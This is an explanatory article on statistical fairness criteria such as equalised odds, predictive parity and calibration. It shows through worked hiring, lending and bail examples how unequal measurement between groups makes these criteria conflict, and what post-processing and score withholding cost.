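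The result extends to equal error rates by comparing only people with the same outcome, and to calibration by comparing features and outcomes jointly. Predictive parity is harder to cover because it compares ratios of averages, so the paper expands the ratio into a series of simpler differences. The result applies whenever the relevant distributions differ at all, whereas the theorems by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues require unequal base rates.

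Because the theorem is so general, the criterion that fails could concern any statistical difference between the groups, including one that nobody would consider unfair, and groups of real people always differ in some way. The theorem shows that a finite checklist cannot prove two groups' data to be identical, which is a much more demanding standard than what most people mean by fairness. Someone with moral reasons to care about two or three specific criteria can still check those, and Matsui Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria deliberately for each setting. They also point out that if the criteria of interest are all combinations of a fixed number of features, that number of checks is enough.

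The remaining differences can also be small. Under a mild technical condition, the largest possible difference shrinks as the list of criteria grows, as long as the list includes those that capture the most variation in the data. In the paper's experiment on COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two such criteria. However, these were mathematically derived directions, and an auditor who checked two familiar criteria, such as equal approval rates and equal opportunity, would not have the same guarantee.

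## Why do the criteria fail when one group supplies more information?

The theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues apply only when base rates differ. The criteria can also fail when base rates are equal, because the available data may predict outcomes more accurately for one group (the better-measured group) than for the other (the worse-measured group). For example, one group may have longer credit histories but be no more likely to repay.

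### A test that is clearer for one group

Patty and Penn study this problem with a simple model of hiring. Each applicant is either qualified or not, and takes a test that proves they are qualified, proves they are not, or gives an unclear result. The test is conclusive with the same probability, f, for qualified and unqualified applicants, so an unclear result carries no information and the employer has to rely on the base rate.

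Patty and Penn leave the numbers open. Suppose that half the applicants in each of two groups are qualified, and that f is 0.6 for group A but only 0.2 for group B. With 100 applicants in each group, the results are:

| Test result | Group A: qualified / unqualified | Group B: qualified / unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly good | 30 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Unclear | 20 / 20 | 40 / 40 |
| Certainly bad | 0 / 30 | 0 / 10 |

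Applicants with the same result have the same chance of being qualified, whichever group they belong to. For an unclear result, that chance is 50 percent. If the employer uses these chances (1, 0.5 and 0) as scores, the scores satisfy calibration within groups.

If an employer gains B from a good hire and loses C from a bad one, hiring someone is worthwhile when their chance of being qualified is at least C / (B + C). People with unclear results meet this threshold if B is at least as large as C. The threshold is the same for every group, so the employer either hires everyone with an unclear result (the lenient rule) or rejects them all (the strict rule).

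| | Lenient rule: A | Lenient rule: B | Strict rule: A | Strict rule: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number hired | 70 | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| False omission rate | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Both rules violate equalised odds. Under the lenient rule, an unqualified applicant from group B is twice as likely to get the job as one from group A. Under the strict rule, a qualified applicant from group A is three times as likely to get it as one from group B. The lenient rule satisfies equal opportunity but violates predictive parity, and the strict rule does the reverse.

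But the employer held everyone to the same standard. Two applicants with the same result always got the same decision, and the weakest person hired had the same chance of being qualified in each group. Group A has the lower false discovery rate under the lenient rule because a larger share of its hires were certain to be qualified. This is an example of infra-marginality, which means that an average over everyone selected does not reveal the threshold applied to the last person selected.

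Poor measurement also doesn't always hurt the people it affects. An employer using the lenient rule gives group B the benefit of the doubt and hires more of its members, while one using the strict rule turns away most of the group's qualified applicants. If the positive decision were detention before trial, the lenient rule would be the harmful one, because a court using it would jail 80 percent of the people in group B who would not reoffend, compared with 40 percent in group A.

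### Why no policy on unclear results satisfies equalised odds

The employer could also hire only some of the applicants with unclear results, chosen at random. Let d be the share it hires, which may differ between the groups. As long as the employer decides the conclusive cases correctly, the error rates in each group are:

True positive rate = f + d(1 − f)

False positive rate = d(1 − f)

The first rate exceeds the second by f, whatever the employer does about unclear results. Equalised odds requires this difference to be the same in both groups, but it is 0.6 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The employer could satisfy equalised odds only by deciding some conclusive cases wrongly, for instance by refusing applicants from group A whom it knows to be qualified.

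Patty and Penn also conclude that equalised odds is impossible here, but their argument contains a slip. They write that hiring more of the unclear cases lowers the true positive rate and raises the true negative rate. Their own formulas imply the opposite, and hiring more people can't reduce the share of qualified people who get jobs. The conclusion still holds because the two rates move in opposite directions. To match group A's true positive rate, the employer must hire a larger share of the unclear cases in group B than in group A, but to match group A's true negative rate, it must hire a smaller share.

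They are wrong, however, that positive predictive values can be equal only if the employer hires nobody with an unclear result. At equal base rates, the ratio of bad hires to good ones is the same in both groups whenever d(1 − f)/f is the same. This quantity is 2d/3 in group A and 4d in group B, so the positive predictive values match if the employer hires unclear cases from group B at one-sixth of the rate for group A. For example, if it hires all the unclear cases in group A and a sixth of those in group B, about 71 percent of the people hired in each group are qualified.

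Patty and Penn are right that the employer cannot also make the negative predictive values equal. That would require (1 − d)(1 − f)/f to be the same in both groups too. If both quantities were the same across groups, their sum, (1 − f)/f, would be as well, but it is two-thirds for group A and 4 for group B. The employer can achieve predictive parity in the narrow sense, but unless it hires none of the unclear cases, it has to treat people with identical results differently because of their group.

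In this model, unequal base rates don't rule out equalised odds, but a test that is better for one group does. Suppose that the test is equally good for both groups (f = 0.6), but that two-thirds of one group and half of the other are qualified. The formulas for the true and false positive rates don't contain the base rate, so any policy that treats unclear results alike in both groups satisfies equalised odds. Predictive parity still fails under the lenient rule, with false discovery rates of 0.17 and 0.29. The employer might not want to treat unclear results alike, since its break-even point could lie between the two base rates.

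### How the informativeness of a score determines its errors

Few real tests have only three results, but a similar relation holds for any calibrated score. Let h be the score and p the base rate. Among people with a score of h, a share 1 − h have a negative outcome. Averaged over the whole group, the score that belongs to people with a negative outcome is therefore E[h(1 − h)], where E means the average. This equals E[h] − E[h²], or p − E[h²], because calibration makes the average score equal to the base rate. Dividing by the share of people with a negative outcome gives

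average score of people with a negative outcome = (p − E[h²]) / (1 − p).

By the same reasoning, the scores of people with a positive outcome fall short of 1 by (p − E[h²]) / p on average. Pleiss and colleagues derived both formulas while proving that a group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line.

For a given base rate p, both kinds of error depend only on E[h²], the average squared score. It is lowest, at p², when everyone's score is the base rate, and highest, at p, when every score is 0 or 1 and prediction is perfect. It grows as the scores spread out, so it measures how informative they are. Two groups with the same base rate have equal average errors exactly when their scores are equally informative in this sense.

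In the hiring example, 30 percent of group A score 1 and 40 percent score 0.5, so E[h²] is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. By the formula, the average score of unqualified applicants in group A is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. Counting directly gives the same result, because 20 of the 50 unqualified applicants in group A score 0.5 and the other 30 score 0. In group B, E[h²] is 0.3 and the average score of unqualified applicants is 0.4.

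The formula is easier to interpret after rescaling E[h²] to run from 0 to 1. Let I = (E[h²] − p²) / (p(1 − p)), the share of the variance in outcomes that the score explains. The average score is then p(1 − I) for people with a negative outcome and p(1 − I) + I for people with a positive one. The gap between these averages is I, which equals f in the hiring example.

A low value of I may mean that the lender has poor data on people whose behaviour is predictable, or that their behaviour is hard to predict even with good data. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) defines the information that a calibrated score loses as four times the average squared difference between the score and each person's true chance of a positive outcome. Because the score is calibrated, this equals four times the difference between the average squared true chance and E[h²]. Nobody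 observes the true chances, so an auditor usually can't tell which group has lost more information. Comparing the scores shows this only if the true chances have a similar distribution in both groups.

Like the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, the formula concerns average scores, so it does not rule out equal error rates at a particular cutoff. Suppose that half of one group score 0.8 and half score 0.2, while a lender with better data on a second group gives its members scores of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 in equal numbers. The base rate is 50 percent in both groups. With a cutoff of 0.5, the lender approves half of each group, 80 percent of those approved repay, and the error rates are the same in both groups. The extra information about the second group changes no decisions at this cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, it leads the lender to refuse the people who score 0.6, which lowers the second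 group's true positive rate to 0.5, while the first group's remains 0.8.

When base rates also differ, the formula helps separate the two sources of unequal errors. Using ProPublica's counts for COMPAS, we can score each defendant by the share of people of the same race and risk label who reoffended. These scores explain 7.6 percent of the variance in reoffending among black defendants and 8.7 percent among white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the average score is 0.475 for black defendants and 0.359 for white defendants. Making the labels equally informative would close only about 5 percent of that gap, so nearly all of it comes from the difference in base rates. The COMPAS dispute is therefore a poor guide to what happens when one group is better measured.

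### Unequal signals in the economics of discrimination

Economists studied unequal measurement long before computer scientists did, in work on statistical discrimination. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, described an employer who dislikes no group but sees only an imperfect test of each applicant's ability. The score is the applicant's true ability plus a random error. The employer's best prediction is a weighted average of the applicant's score and the average for their group, with less weight on the score if the test is less reliable. Most of the paper concerns groups that the employer believes differ in ability. In a "further case" at the end, the test has larger errors for black applicants, so the employer gives more weight to the scores of white applicants.

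Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, worked out what follows when the groups have the same average ability. The employer's prediction is

predicted ability = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score,

where γ (gamma) is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in ability. Suppose that average ability is 50 in both groups and that γ is 0.8 for white workers and 0.4 for black workers. For a test score of 70, the employer predicts an ability of 66 if the worker is white and 58 if the worker is black. For a score of 30, the predictions are 34 and 42. The average prediction is 50 in both groups, so if employers pay workers their predicted ability, both groups earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain defined group discrimination in economic terms, as unequal average pay for groups that are equally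 productive on average, and concluded that less reliable tests do not produce it by themselves.

Aigner and Cain also calculated the average prediction for workers with a given true ability, which is (1 − γ) × group average + γ × true ability. A worker whose true ability is 70 can expect a prediction of 66 if white and 58 if black. The formula is the same as for calibrated scores, with γ in place of I, the group average in place of the base rate, and ability in place of an outcome of 1 or 0. Aigner and Cain therefore knew in 1977 about the pattern that violates equalised odds, but did not count it as discrimination between groups, because the less able black workers gain as much as the more able ones lose. Someone who favours equalised odds has to reject this offsetting, on the ground that an underpaid worker gains nothing when another is overpaid.

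The gains and losses cancel only if the employer hires everyone and adjusts their pay. Aigner and Cain also considered employers who hire only from the top of the range, an idea they took from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. In their most extreme example, the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for black workers, and the wage is fixed at average productivity. Given the costs of hiring and of mistakes, employers would hire half of the white workers and none of the black workers, even though the two groups have identical abilities. This is the strict rule with f = 1 for one group and f = 0 for the other. Aigner and Cain thought the example was more relevant to college admissions than to jobs, and doubted that statistical theories explain much discrimination in the labour market. That doubt applies less to loans and bail, where the decision is usually yes or no and an uncertain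 prediction can exclude a person altogether.

Because an employer can refuse applicants, the better-measured group is also more valuable to it. Chambers and Echenique (2018) describe the argument that a worker whose group sends a more informative signal may be worth more to a firm even before the firm sees the signal. Suppose an employer gains 1 from a good hire and loses 2 from a bad one, and so follows the strict rule. It earns 30 from every 100 applicants in group A but only 10 from every 100 in group B, so it has a reason to recruit from group A before anybody takes the test.

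Aigner and Cain found one other way for unreliable tests to lower a group's average pay. An employer who dislikes risk will reduce each wage to allow for the uncertainty that remains after the test, and will deduct more from workers whose test is less reliable. Aigner and Cain doubted that this effect was large enough to explain the pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent between black and white workers with the same schooling. Large firms can absorb a few bad hires, and firms that mind the risk less would bid up the wages of underpaid workers. A large deduction would also create a market for tests better suited to the group.

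### When the same test result is weaker evidence for one group

The three-result test is unusual in that the employer has no use for knowing an applicant's group. More often, a good result is less reliable for the worse-measured group. Patty and Penn give an example in which half of the men and half of the women are qualified, and half of each group pass a test. Of those who pass, 80 percent of the men are qualified but only 60 percent of the women. An employer who gains 1 from a good hire and loses 2 from a bad one should hire only applicants with at least a two-thirds chance of being qualified, so it hires every man who passes and no women. If it instead gains 2 from a good hire and loses 1 from a bad one, the threshold falls to one-third. It then hires every woman, including those who failed (40 percent of whom are qualified), but still only the men who passed. In both versions, the employer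 applies the same threshold to men and women for the chance of being qualified.

Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity would all still fail if the applicants' sex were hidden from the employer. With equal numbers of men and women, 70 percent of all those who pass are qualified, so an employer who requires at least a two-thirds chance that an applicant is qualified would hire everyone who passes. The true positive rate would then be 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, which violates equal opportunity and equalised odds. The false discovery rate would be 0.2 for men and 0.4 for women, which violates predictive parity.

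Ignoring the group can reverse which group gets more of the places. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues) analyses a selector who fills a fixed share of places from two groups with the same distribution of ability, one of which has noisier scores. When there are places for fewer than half of the candidates, choosing the highest raw scores favours the group with noisier scores, because random errors push more of its scores to the extremes, whereas choosing the highest predicted abilities favours the better-measured group, because predictions for the other group stay closer to the average. Both effects reverse when there are places for more than half of the candidates.

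In the earlier example, both groups of workers have an average ability of 50, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 for one group and 0.4 for the other. If ability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, an employer who wants a predicted ability of at least 60 will require a test score of at least 62.5 from the better-measured group and 75 from the worse-measured one. This employer hires 13 percent of the better-measured group and 6 percent of the other. An employer who hires everyone with a raw score of at least 60 takes 19 percent of the better-measured group and 26 percent of the other.

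Emelianov and colleagues consider unequal noise a nearly universal feature of selection. It can come from the candidates, whose test performance may vary more in one group, or from the selector, who may have little experience of one group. They note that only one of France's 40 largest listed companies had a woman as chief executive between 2016 and 2020, which left few examples for learning how to judge female candidates. Aigner and Cain cited evidence from the early 1970s that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in American college admissions, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

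Training can add to the problem even when a test contains useful information about everyone. Patty and Penn quote an example from Chouldechova and Roth, in which students from the majority hire tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score, while minority students do not. The same score then predicts different college results for the two groups. If a developer trains a single model to minimise total errors without using group membership, it will mostly fit the majority, because there are more of them, and will make more errors about the minority. Letting the model use group membership could improve its predictions for the minority without any new data. More often, an auditor sees only that scores vary more in one group. As Emelianov and colleagues point out, the auditor cannot tell from the scores alone whether the test is noisier for that group or its members' abilities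 vary more.

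## What happens to the better-measured group when equalised odds or equal opportunity is enforced?

An employer whose test is better for one group can satisfy equalised odds only by wrongly deciding some cases where the test is conclusive. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this while losing as little accuracy as possible. Their method, post-processing, leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its decisions. It uses each person's score and group, and past data on how scores, groups and outcomes relate, but none of the features behind the score. It is still a standard tool ten years later. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses randomised post-processing to equalise error rates before turning to the conflict with predictive parity, and notes that the method loses no information beyond what the criterion requires.

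### How post-processing works

The method starts by drawing an ROC curve for each group. The curve plots the group's true positive rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis) as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. It runs from (0, 0), where nobody gets a yes, to (1, 1), where everybody does. A score that predicts no better than chance gives the diagonal, and the better the score predicts, the closer the curve comes to the top-left corner, where every decision is correct.

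In the hiring example, the test is conclusive for 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Group A's curve goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6), where the employer hires everyone who is certainly good, then to (0.4, 1), where it also hires the unclear cases, and finally to (1, 1). Group B's curve has corners at (0, 0.2) and (0.8, 1).

Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but their curves may meet only at the ends. The employer can solve this problem by randomising. It picks two thresholds for a group, rejects everyone below the lower one, accepts everyone above the higher one, and flips a weighted coin for each person in between. The group's error rates then lie on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on its curve, at a position set by the coin's weight. By varying the thresholds and the weight, the employer can reach any point between the group's curve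 (with any dents bridged by straight lines) and the diagonal.

No choice of thresholds or randomisation can put a group above its own ROC curve. All groups can therefore reach a point only if it lies on or below every group's curve, and the best such points follow whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate. The decision-maker picks the point on this lower edge with the smallest expected loss, then finds the thresholds and randomisation that bring each group to it. For a group with a higher curve, this means deciding some cases by chance even though the score could distinguish them.

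If the system gives only a yes or a no, the calculation is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For each of two groups, it finds the probability that an original yes stays a yes and the probability that an original no becomes one. The error rates and the total loss from errors are all weighted sums of these four probabilities, so the program can minimise the loss while keeping the error rates equal. For a continuous score, Hardt and colleagues use a numerical search instead.

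In the original loan table, the lender approved 70 percent of orange repayers and 40 percent of orange defaulters, against 40 and 20 percent for the blue group. Suppose that a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 2. The program's most profitable solution keeps a random 62.5 percent of the orange approvals and cancels the rest. It keeps all the blue approvals and also approves 6.25 percent of the blue applicants who were refused. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.44 and a false positive rate of 0.25. The two curves cross at this point, so neither group ends up below its own curve, but the lender's profit still falls from 12 to 6.25.

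Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best that the available features allow, no other method of satisfying equalised odds has a smaller loss than post-processing that score. Most real scores fall short of this ideal, and hundreds of later papers proposed methods that were supposed to do better, for example by adjusting the training data or the training process. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested a selection of these methods by training 11,000 models on six data sets. Earlier comparisons had often been unequal, because the rival methods started from a better model or met the criterion only approximately. After Cruz and Hardt corrected for both problems, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of disparity. Their data were all tabular, such as census records, so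 the result may not extend to images or text. For the kinds of data that lenders and courts mostly use, though, the loss seems to come from the criterion itself rather than from post-processing.

### Two ways to satisfy equal opportunity

Group A's curve lies above group B's until the false positive rate reaches 0.8, where both have a true positive rate of 1. The lower edge is therefore group B's curve. The employer can keep treating group B as before, but it has to worsen group A's error rates to match group B's.

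How the employer does this depends on which rule it was using. Suppose it gains 1 from a good hire and loses 2 from a bad one, so it follows the strict rule and hires only people it knows to be qualified. It hires 10 of the 50 qualified applicants in group B, so it may hire only 10 of the 50 in group A. It must turn away 20 of the 30 people in group A whom it knows to be qualified. If the loss from a bad hire is small enough, the employer follows the lenient rule instead and hires 80 percent of group B's unqualified applicants. To match this rate in group A, it must hire 20 of the 30 people it knows to be unqualified. Under either rule, the share of correct decisions in group A falls from 80 to 60 percent, the same as in group B, where nothing changes.

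Equal opportunity is less demanding. The lenient rule already satisfies it. Under the strict rule, the employer could again refuse two-thirds of group A's certainly good applicants, but it could also raise group B's true positive rate to 0.6 by hiring half of the group's unclear cases. With 100 applicants in each group, the results are:

| | Hired from A: qualified / unqualified | Hired from B: qualified / unqualified | Employer's profit |
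|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, no criterion | 30 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 40 |
| Refuse two-thirds of A's certainly good | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 20 |
| Hire half of B's unclear cases | 30 / 0 | 30 / 20 | 20 |

The employer loses the same amount either way, but the applicants fare very differently. Refusing people from group A denies jobs to 20 qualified applicants and helps nobody in group B. Hiring 40 more people from group B, half of them qualified, doesn't affect group A.

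The tie depends on the numbers chosen. Each qualified person refused in group A costs the employer 1. Hiring a qualified person from group B's unclear cases also means hiring an unqualified one, so if a bad hire loses L, the pair costs L − 1. With groups of equal size, hiring from group B is therefore cheaper than refusing people from group A if L is below 2, and more expensive if L is above 2. Changing the rate in a larger group affects more people, so if group A is n times as large as group B, hiring from group B is cheaper whenever n is greater than L − 1. An employer with nine applicants from group A for every one from group B would hire from group B's unclear cases unless a bad hire cost at least ten times what a good one earned.

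Hardt and colleagues say that equal opportunity treats poorly classified groups better than well-classified ones, and that the company bears the cost. In this example, that is true when the worse-measured group is a small minority or when mistakes cost the employer little. When mistakes cost a lot and the groups are of similar size, a profit-seeking employer will satisfy equal opportunity by turning away qualified people from the better-measured group. Both outcomes satisfy the criterion, so an auditor who looks only at the true positive rates can't tell them apart.

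Relaxing equalised odds can also allow a solution that leaves group A no worse off. Cruz and Hardt provide a linear program that lets the error rates differ by a chosen amount. With a tolerance of 20 percentage points, for example, the employer could keep all 30 of its hires from group A and also hire a quarter of group B's unclear cases. The true positive rate would be 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, the false positive rate would be 0 for group A and 0.2 for group B, and the profit would be 30.

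### Losses in credit and census data

In Hardt and colleagues' credit study, white borrowers were the better-measured group. Scores from the credit bureau TransUnion ranged from 300 to 850. The study counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. It assumed that lenders break even on a borrower with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting, so lending to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing a non-defaulter. That break-even point corresponds to a score of 620, which lenders commonly required for a prime-rate loan. The study compared five lending rules across Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers.

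| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Most profitable one for each race | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per race, approving the same share of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per race, with a lottery in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per race, approving the same share of everyone | 69.8% |

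Under the first two rules, black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters. Equal opportunity removes this gap and still lets the lender use its more accurate predictions for white borrowers. Equalised odds doesn't let the lender use them, because it "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group", as Hardt and colleagues put it, and so it costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. Equalised odds also makes lending more cautious, so non-defaulters of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan. The same happens in the hiring example, where an employer afraid of bad hires takes fewer people.

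The study doesn't test unequal measurement alone, because default rates also differed by race and affected the profits. The ROC curves do isolate measurement, since each rate is calculated among people with the same outcome, and they show that predictions were most accurate for the white group. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when the lender can no longer improve its features or data.

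Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, applied equalised-odds thresholds to four prediction tasks from the American census, including income and employment. Across 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed, the thresholds reduced the largest gap in error rates between groups defined by race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but they also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points.

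That second figure overstates the damage. The software chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, whereas the original model was optimised for plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the whole population and 3.2 points for the worst-off group. Tomar calls this levelling down and attributes it to the rule that no solution can lie above the lowest curve. The rule explains why well-measured groups lose accuracy, but not why the worst-off group does too, since group B loses nothing in the hiring example. The worst-off group may lose accuracy because the curves of a dozen groups cross in many places, so the region below all of them can be smaller than the region below any single one. Fitting thresholds to small groups may also add errors.

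Such losses were hard to avoid. When the method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's only 1.7 percent of the time.

### When lost accuracy harms people

Equalised odds always makes decisions about group A less accurate in the hiring example, but less accurate decisions don't always harm the people they concern. An unqualified applicant who is hired by mistake may be glad of it. The effect on group A depends on whether a yes is a benefit or a burden, and on which kind of error the decision-maker adds. In the table below, the burden is detention before trial, so a "certain positive" is someone who is certain to reoffend.

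| Correction | If a yes is a benefit (a job) | If a yes is a burden (detention) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse two-thirds of A's certain positives (either criterion) | Qualified people in A lose jobs | Certain reoffenders in A go free, and the public bears the risk |
| Select two-thirds of A's certain negatives (equalised odds) | Unqualified people in A get jobs, and the employer pays | People in A who would certainly not reoffend go to jail |
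| Select half of B's unclear cases (equal opportunity) | A loses nothing, people in B get jobs, and the employer pays | A loses nothing, but people in B go to jail, half of whom would not reoffend |

The most troubling entry is the detention of people whom the court knows to be harmless. A court would choose this correction if it considered releasing a reoffender worse than jailing someone who would not reoffend. It would already be following the lenient rule, and equalised odds would raise the share of harmless people in group A who are jailed from 40 to 80 percent, the level in group B, without releasing any more people in group B.

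Accuracy can also stay the same while people's prospects change. When the employer hires half of group B's unclear cases, the share of correct decisions about group B remains 60 percent, because 20 wrongful refusals become correct hires and 20 correct refusals become bad hires. But group B gains 40 jobs, and the employer loses half its profit.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, looked for this kind of divergence in UTICalc, a tool that doctors already use to estimate the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. It recommends taking a urine sample by catheter if the chance is at least 2 percent. A positive decision is therefore partly a burden, because a catheter is uncomfortable, and partly a benefit, because it can lead to treatment. In 2022 the developers removed race from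 the model and added the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. The revision brought the true positive rates for Black and non-Black children significantly closer together. Under the revised model, 27 Black children gained a catheter recommendation and 7 lost one, while 8 non-Black children gained one and 35 lost one.

Anderson and colleagues then estimated the value of the care with a decision tree that covered testing, antibiotics and resistant infections. On a scale where higher is better, the average was 0.9504 for the old version and 0.9499 for the new one. The gap between the two groups of children narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007, but not by a statistically significant amount. The result suggests that a better equal-opportunity score isn't proof of better care, but it doesn't show that the revision had no effect on patients. The counts cover fewer than 300 children,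 so the analysis could have missed a modest improvement. The values were also based on what an insurer or patient might pay, which is a poor measure of a child's discomfort.

Advertising gives an example in which a positive decision clearly benefits the person. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that had to show high-stakes adverts fairly to men and women. Under some market conditions, the constraint made men worse off without helping women, because the platform's cheapest way to reach equality was to show men fewer adverts. Requiring the platform to show as many adverts in total as before prevented this. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) studied a real system, which Meta had built to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the targeted disparities but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer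 people saw adverts for opportunities. Neither case involved equalised odds, but both show that a rule requiring only equality can be met by offering less.

A fixed total would also help in the hiring example, but it would reduce the employer's profit. Suppose the employer has to fill the same 40 jobs as under the strict rule while satisfying equalised odds. It would hire 20 people from each group, including 15 qualified people from each. Group B would gain ten jobs, so group A's loss would at least bring some benefit to group B. But the employer would turn away 20 people from group A whom it knew to be qualified, while hiring 10 others from that group with unclear results. Its profit would fall to 10, half of what it earns under equalised odds without the fixed total.

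### Keeping calibration by withholding scores

Post-processing for equalised odds changes decisions in ways that break the link between a prediction and its meaning. Pleiss and colleagues wanted to keep calibration within groups and equalise a single cost, such as the generalised false positive rate (the average score of people with a negative outcome). To withhold information about the group with the lower cost, their algorithm picks a random share of its members and replaces each of their scores with the group's base rate. That share, α (alpha), is

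α = (cost in the worse-predicted group − cost in the better-predicted group) / (cost of giving everyone in the better-predicted group the base rate − cost in the better-predicted group).

In the hiring example, unqualified applicants have an average score of 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If everyone in group A were given the base rate as their score, the average for unqualified applicants in that group would be 0.5. The algorithm therefore replaces the scores of (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), or two-thirds, of group A with the base rate. Of the 30 certainly good applicants in group A, 10 keep their score of 1, and of the 30 certainly bad applicants, 10 keep their score of 0. The other 80 have a score of 0.5. Group B has the same distribution of scores, so the test is now no more informative for group A than for group B.

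The scores stay calibrated because the people who lose their original scores are a random sample of the group, and half of them are qualified, which matches their new score. An employer using the strict rule will now hire 10 people from group A, and one using the lenient rule will hire 90. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing gives the same numbers here because the base rates are equal. When base rates differ, post-processing can equalise both error rates but gives up calibration, while withholding keeps calibration but equalises only the chosen measure of error.

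Pleiss and colleagues proved that, if nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-predicted group, no calibrated scores with equal costs have lower error rates than the ones their algorithm produces. They still objected to using it for two reasons. It achieves equality by making predictions worse for one group, which any solution to the same problem must also do. It also treats members of that group unequally. Two applicants from group A may both have proved that they are qualified, but the algorithm can disregard the proof of one of them, chosen at random. Another algorithm might spread the loss more evenly, but it would make at least as many errors in total.

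Their experiments gave three different results. In the first, they predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year and equalised the generalised false negative rate between women and men, so that recruiters would not underestimate women's salaries more than men's. The algorithm achieved this by withholding some men's scores. But when a score stays calibrated, raising one error rate also raises the other, so men's false positive rate rose too. It was already higher than women's, and the gap widened.

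The second experiment predicted heart disease among 906 adults, comparing middle-aged people with seniors. Because a missed illness is worse than a false alarm, false negatives counted three times as much as false positives. The two groups' weighted error rates were already nearly equal, so the algorithm withheld little information and added few errors. Pleiss and colleagues considered this the only one of the three cases in which their method was viable. Even with equal weighted error rates, one group had relatively more false alarms and the other more missed illnesses.

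For COMPAS, withholding information about white defendants could not equalise the generalised false positive rates of black and white defendants. Even if every white defendant's score were the white base rate, which is 0.39 on ProPublica's counts, the average score for white non-reoffenders would still be below the 0.475 calculated for black non-reoffenders from the risk labels. Raising the white average further would require scores that were worse than uninformative, and those scores would not be calibrated.

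Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the most meaningful improvement would be to make predictions for black defendants more accurate by using more data or more relevant features. Under the formula for calibrated scores, the average score for black non-reoffenders would fall to 0.39 only if the scores explained about 23 percent of the variance in reoffending among black defendants, three times as much as the risk labels explain. Even then, the false positive rates would be equal only if the court ignored everything it knew about individual white defendants.

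Withholding is easy to apply because the open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes the algorithm. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, warns users that the algorithm works by reducing performance for one group and does not guarantee fairness.

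## What happens when equal false discovery rates are enforced?

Suppose a lender uses scores that are calibrated within groups and approves everyone with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying. If every approved applicant has a 99 percent chance of repaying in one group and a 91 percent chance in the other, the groups' false discovery rates are 1 percent and 9 percent, although the lender applied the same threshold to both.

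False discovery rates are also subject to infra-marginality, because they average over everyone approved, including people far above the threshold. A single threshold on calibrated scores therefore equalises them only if approved people happen to have the same average score in both groups.

To enforce predictive parity, this lender would have to approve riskier people from the first group. If some rejected members of that group have a 50 percent chance of repaying, approving about 20 of them for every 100 people already approved would raise the group's false discovery rate to 9 percent. The lender could not lower the second group's rate to 1 percent instead, because nobody in that group is safe enough.

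### Outcome tests in policing

Economists use the same comparison to look for discrimination. In 1957 Gary Becker proposed what is now called the outcome test. He reasoned that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, lenders must be approving only exceptionally reliable minority applicants. Researchers who study the police apply the test to searches of drivers by comparing hit rates, the shares of searches that find contraband such as drugs or weapons. They treat a lower hit rate for one group as a sign that officers search its members on weaker evidence. A hit rate is the positive predictive value of the decision to search, so the outcome test is a check for predictive parity. The forum post *appearing unfair in the wrong direction* lists more than ten other names for this measure or closely related measures, from fields including medicine and psychological testing.

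*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple case in which the outcome test goes wrong. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10 percent chance will find contraband in 75 percent of their searches of white drivers but only 50 percent of their searches of black drivers. The test would indicate bias against black drivers, even though the officers ignored race.

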